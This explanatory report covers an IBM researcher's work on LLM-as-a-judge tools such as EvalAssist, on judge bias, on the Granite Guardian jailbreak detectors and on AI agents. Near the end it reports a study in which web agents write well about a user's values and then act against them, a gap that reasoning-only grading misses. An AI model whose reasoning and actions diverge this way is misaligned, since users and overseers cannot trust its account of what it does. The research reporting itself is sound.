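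The description for HAI-GEN (2025) was almost identical, but the program focused more on AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. According to HAI-GEN's *Program*, one panel covered agents for discovery and creative problem solving, and participants spent the last session inventing stories about future co-creation with agents. Geyer and Weisz chaired a panel on agency and transparency.

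At IUI 2026, Geyer and Weisz organized AgentCraft instead of HAI-GEN, which is not among the eight workshops that ACM IUI's *Workshops* lists. Karthik Dinakar of the AI company Pienso and Henry Lieberman of MIT co-organized the full-day workshop, which was about developing AI agents. It focused mainly on the trouble developers have understanding and debugging what their agents do, and deciding when a person should step in.

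Geyer also curated that conference's workshops and tutorials with Dinakar, Patricia Kahr and Antonela Tommasel, according to Cyprus Conferences' *ACM IUI 2026* (2026). The conference took place in Limassol, Cyprus, in July 2026, and 245 of the 330 people there attended at least one workshop or tutorial.

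## What has he done in generative AI, and what is his position now?

In November 2025, IBM Research's website listed Geyer as Chief Scientist for Human-Centered AI, Principal Research Scientist and ACM Distinguished Member. His Bluesky profile that month extended the first title to human-centered trustworthy AI. But according to IBM's *Kush R Varshney, PhD*, Varshney leads IBM Research's strategy in that field, so "chief scientist" probably doesn't mean that Geyer runs the whole program. In March 2026, ACM IUI (2026) still listed his affiliation as IBM Research, without a job title.

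Much of his recent research addresses the problem that generative AI can produce text far faster than people can check it. One remedy, called LLM-as-a-judge, is to have a second language model check the text. The user states a criterion, such as whether a summary is faithful to an article, and the model grades each output against it. Older automatic methods compared an output with a reference answer, which many tasks lack. The technique also works on text written by people, and Geyer used it this way in a 2025 study of IBM's product managers.

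### Grading product managers' plans

Many software teams use a method called agile development, working in short cycles of typically two to four weeks. When a job is too big for one cycle, a product manager describes it in a document called an epic, which the team breaks down into smaller tasks. An epic often covers the problem, the proposed solution, its value to customers and the requirements. If it is vague, developers may misjudge the time they need or build the feature badly. In *A Case Study Investigating the Role of Generative AI in Quality Evaluations*, Geyer, He and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model could help managers improve their epics.

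The researchers started from IBM's standard template and worked with two of the company's agile development experts to define what a good version of each part looks like. Their rubric has eight elements, including the title, the problem statement, user stories (what each kind of user needs) and a list of what the project leaves out. They built an experimental tool, Epic Evaluator, on a version of the Llama 3 language model. A manager pastes in an epic, and the tool identifies which elements are present. It rates each one high, medium or low, explains the rating and suggests improvements. The group settled on a separate prompt for each element instead of one long prompt, and the separate prompts gave relevant and stable results.

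Geyer and his co-authors interviewed 17 product managers for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked how the managers wrote epics, then showed them the rubric, followed by screenshots of the tool's assessments. Twelve managers saw assessments of their own epics. The other five hadn't supplied one in time, so they saw assessments of sample epics.

Twelve of the 17 managers were satisfied with the rubric, and many wanted to use it as a guide. Seven pointed out that it lacked acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished feature must meet. The managers wrote epics in very different ways. One created bare placeholder epics to get an idea into the system for discussion, and another's team sometimes skipped sections that weren't relevant. Both kinds of epic would score poorly on a fixed rubric, so managers wanted to customize it. But several also wanted more consistency between teams, which a rubric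 that every team can rewrite won't do much to provide.

A harder problem is that managers look for some things that aren't in the epic. One manager first checked whether a project fitted the current strategy, because a lot of the work under way did not. A language model that sees only the epic could give a high rating to a clear, complete description of a project IBM has no reason to build. Geyer and colleagues acknowledged that the model's assessments were less useful because it lacked knowledge of the field and the people involved.

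The researchers concluded that the approach was viable and that managers wanted it. The interviews are decent evidence of demand, although the first participants were found through a technology pilot and IBM's agile leadership and may have been unusually receptive. The interviews are weaker evidence that the tool works, because the managers were reacting to screenshots and the study did not follow their epics into development. One manager guessed that better epics would save five days of meetings.

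### EvalAssist, step by step

Epic Evaluator applied a rubric that its developers had written. EvalAssist, a more general tool, lets people write and test their own criteria. It followed a 2024 prototype, EvaluLLM. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight domain experts about the prototype and found that people needed help writing criteria that would align the model's grades with their own preferences. Geyer was the last of the eight authors.

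*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the newer tool with four summaries of a news article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. The user first writes a criterion for a good summary and lists the possible grades, here yes and no. The user then pastes in the summaries and, optionally, the grade they expect for each. The user expects only the second summary to pass. The model fails all four summaries, with the explanation that the second merely copies the article's first two paragraphs.

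This disagreement is useful because it makes the user decide what they meant. If copying is acceptable, they can say so in the criterion and run the test again. They can also decide that the model's grade is fair and change their own, or try a different model as the judge.

Grading each output separately is called direct assessment. EvalAssist also offers pairwise comparison, in which the model chooses the better output from every possible pair. The second of the four summaries, which failed under direct assessment, ranks first here by winning all three of its comparisons, while the others win two, one and none. The results are compatible because the best of four summaries may still not be good enough. Pairwise comparison is better at picking up small differences, but *N* outputs require *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, so a hundred outputs need 4,950.

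In both modes, the model usually writes an assessment first, and a further prompt condenses it into the explanation the user sees. To reach a verdict, the program calculates how likely the model is to produce each permitted answer and picks the most likely one, so the verdict is always usable but may be wrong.

The program also repeats the test with the options in a different order. If it first showed the model summary A and then summary B, it now shows B first. A model that picks whichever comes first will change its verdict, and the program flags the inconsistency in red as positional bias. The program checks direct assessment in a similar way, by reordering the possible grades.

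Once satisfied, the user exports the criterion and applies it to the full dataset with a Python toolkit. Testing on a small sample first lets the user fix a badly worded criterion before running it on thousands of outputs.

The researchers compared the two modes with 15 data scientists, software engineers and AI engineers at IBM, some of whom had used EvalAssist before. Participants judged summaries, e-mails and answers to questions, doing each kind of task once in each mode, and stopped when they were satisfied with their criterion. They ran 131 evaluations across the 90 tasks, about one and a half per task, so they often did little or no retesting.

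They ran more evaluations under direct assessment and found its explanations more helpful. They preferred direct assessment when they wanted clarity and control over individual items, and pairwise comparison for subtle or subjective judgments. They may have run more evaluations because direct assessment encourages people to improve their criteria, or because it makes a satisfactory criterion harder to write.

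Participants responded to disagreements with the model by making the criterion more specific to the task, switching models or changing their own grades. Agreement between person and model therefore doesn't show that the criterion captures what the person originally wanted. A criterion that fits a handful of examples may also fail on a larger set. Ashktorab and colleagues recommended showing users a wider range of tasks to keep them from making their criteria too specific.

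Geyer announced EvalAssist's open-source release on Bluesky on 16 June 2025. By July, several hundred people inside IBM had used it, according to *EvalAssist: A Human-Centered Tool for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper by nine members of the team.

### How far can people trust an AI judge?

Geyer also co-authored *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), in which Jiayi Ye and colleagues measured 12 kinds of bias in such judges. They altered answers in ways that shouldn't affect the grade, such as by padding them or adding a fake citation, and checked whether the verdict changed. Advanced models did well overall but still showed significant biases in some tasks. dblp lists Geyer as the eighth of 12 authors.

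EvalAssist's built-in check detects only positional bias. A judge model that prefers long answers will prefer them in either order, so it passes the check. Models may also favor their own writing, and users can partly avoid this by choosing a different model as the judge. Ashktorab and colleagues presented the positional check as a first step and recommended adding indicators for other biases.

People who lack examples for testing a criterion can have EvalAssist generate some. But if the same model helps write the criterion, generates the examples and grades them, it may miss the same problems at every stage. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI practitioners raised the risk of this circular evaluation and of biases building up from one stage to the next. They also wanted examples based on real material and better coverage of unusual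 cases.

The team responded by letting users base the generated examples on real documents, vary the imagined people behind them and search for borderline cases. These features should make the tests more varied, but an independent standard still requires someone to grade examples by hand. EvalAssist has a place to enter those grades, but users have to provide enough of them.

Newer models have not removed the need for this. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for public discussion of data centers and environmental justice, compared how two OpenAI models judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Human raters had labeled 185 of the claims, and 9.5% of their labels were "unsupported." GPT-4o gave that label to 3.8% of the claims and the much newer GPT-6 Astra to 13.5%.

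GPT-4o nevertheless agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other (88.6%), which made it reliable by the study's standard. But so few claims were unsupported that a judge that approved every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of the human labels. The same caution applies to the agreement figures in EvalAssist, because someone who tests a criterion mostly on good outputs will learn little about whether the judge catches bad ones.

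### Guardrails and design principles

EvalAssist users choose what to check for, but a company may also want to screen for common risks without writing its own tests. Granite Guardian, IBM's set of guardrail models, does this and can work alongside any language model. The models check prompts and responses for risks such as social bias, violent or sexual content, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. When a system answers questions from retrieved documents, they also check whether the documents are relevant and whether the answer is faithful to them.

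In *Granite Guardian* (2025), Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues reported that their models were good at finding jailbreaks and problems with retrieved documents, which earlier detection systems often missed. They trained the models on human labels and synthetic data. Geyer was the 19th of 22 authors.

*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 CHI paper, gives more general advice to people who design products. Weisz is the first of its six authors and Geyer the last. One of its six principles covers variability, because the same prompt can produce different results each time. Another is to help users deal with imperfect output. The paper also covers mental models and appropriate trust, which Geyer had studied with earlier systems.

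A fairly stable group did most of this work. Zahra Ashktorab, Michael Desmond, Elizabeth Daly, Qian Pan and Hyo Jin Do worked on EvalAssist, and Ashktorab and Pan had also worked on the WordBot study. Michelle Brachman co-wrote the study of epics and was first author of two papers on how office workers use language models and would like to use them.

The author lists don't show who did what. Last place often goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work, but practice varies, and very little can be inferred from being 19th of 22. Geyer's part is easier to see in the study of epics, on which he was first author. dblp also lists *Hide or Highlight* (2025), with Do as his only co-author. *Hide or Highlight* examines how users' trust is affected by the way an AI system indicates the factuality of its statements.

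### AI agents and statements on risk

Geyer's research in 2026 included AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. ACM IUI's *Accepted papers* lists him as the eighth of ten authors on *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*. In that study, Simret Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave such agents either general values or concrete preferences. General values led the agents to explore and reflect more, while concrete preferences made them more efficient but narrower.

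Whatever stood out on the page also strongly influenced the agents, and the researchers found a persistent gap between the values in the instructions and the agents' actions. For example, if someone tells an agent to shop sustainably, but the site puts a large "best seller" label on a less sustainable product, the agent may write sensibly about sustainability and then buy the best seller. A judge that graded only the agent's written reasoning would miss this failure.

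Geyer appears to have said little in public about AI risk in his own name. His 2025 Bluesky posts are mostly about papers, conferences and software. The nearest thing to a personal statement is what he and Dugan said about automation and workers in their 2020 talk.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from March 2025, Erik Miehling and 13 colleagues argue that developers focus too much on individual models. They say fairly simple agents may develop advanced abilities by interacting with each other and their surroundings, so testing each model alone can underestimate a system's abilities and risks. Geyer is the last author, but the argument is the group's and not necessarily his own.

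The AgentCraft organizers' joint workshop description, published by ACM IUI, is more practical. They call for interfaces that let people oversee an agent's plans and decisions as well as its actions.
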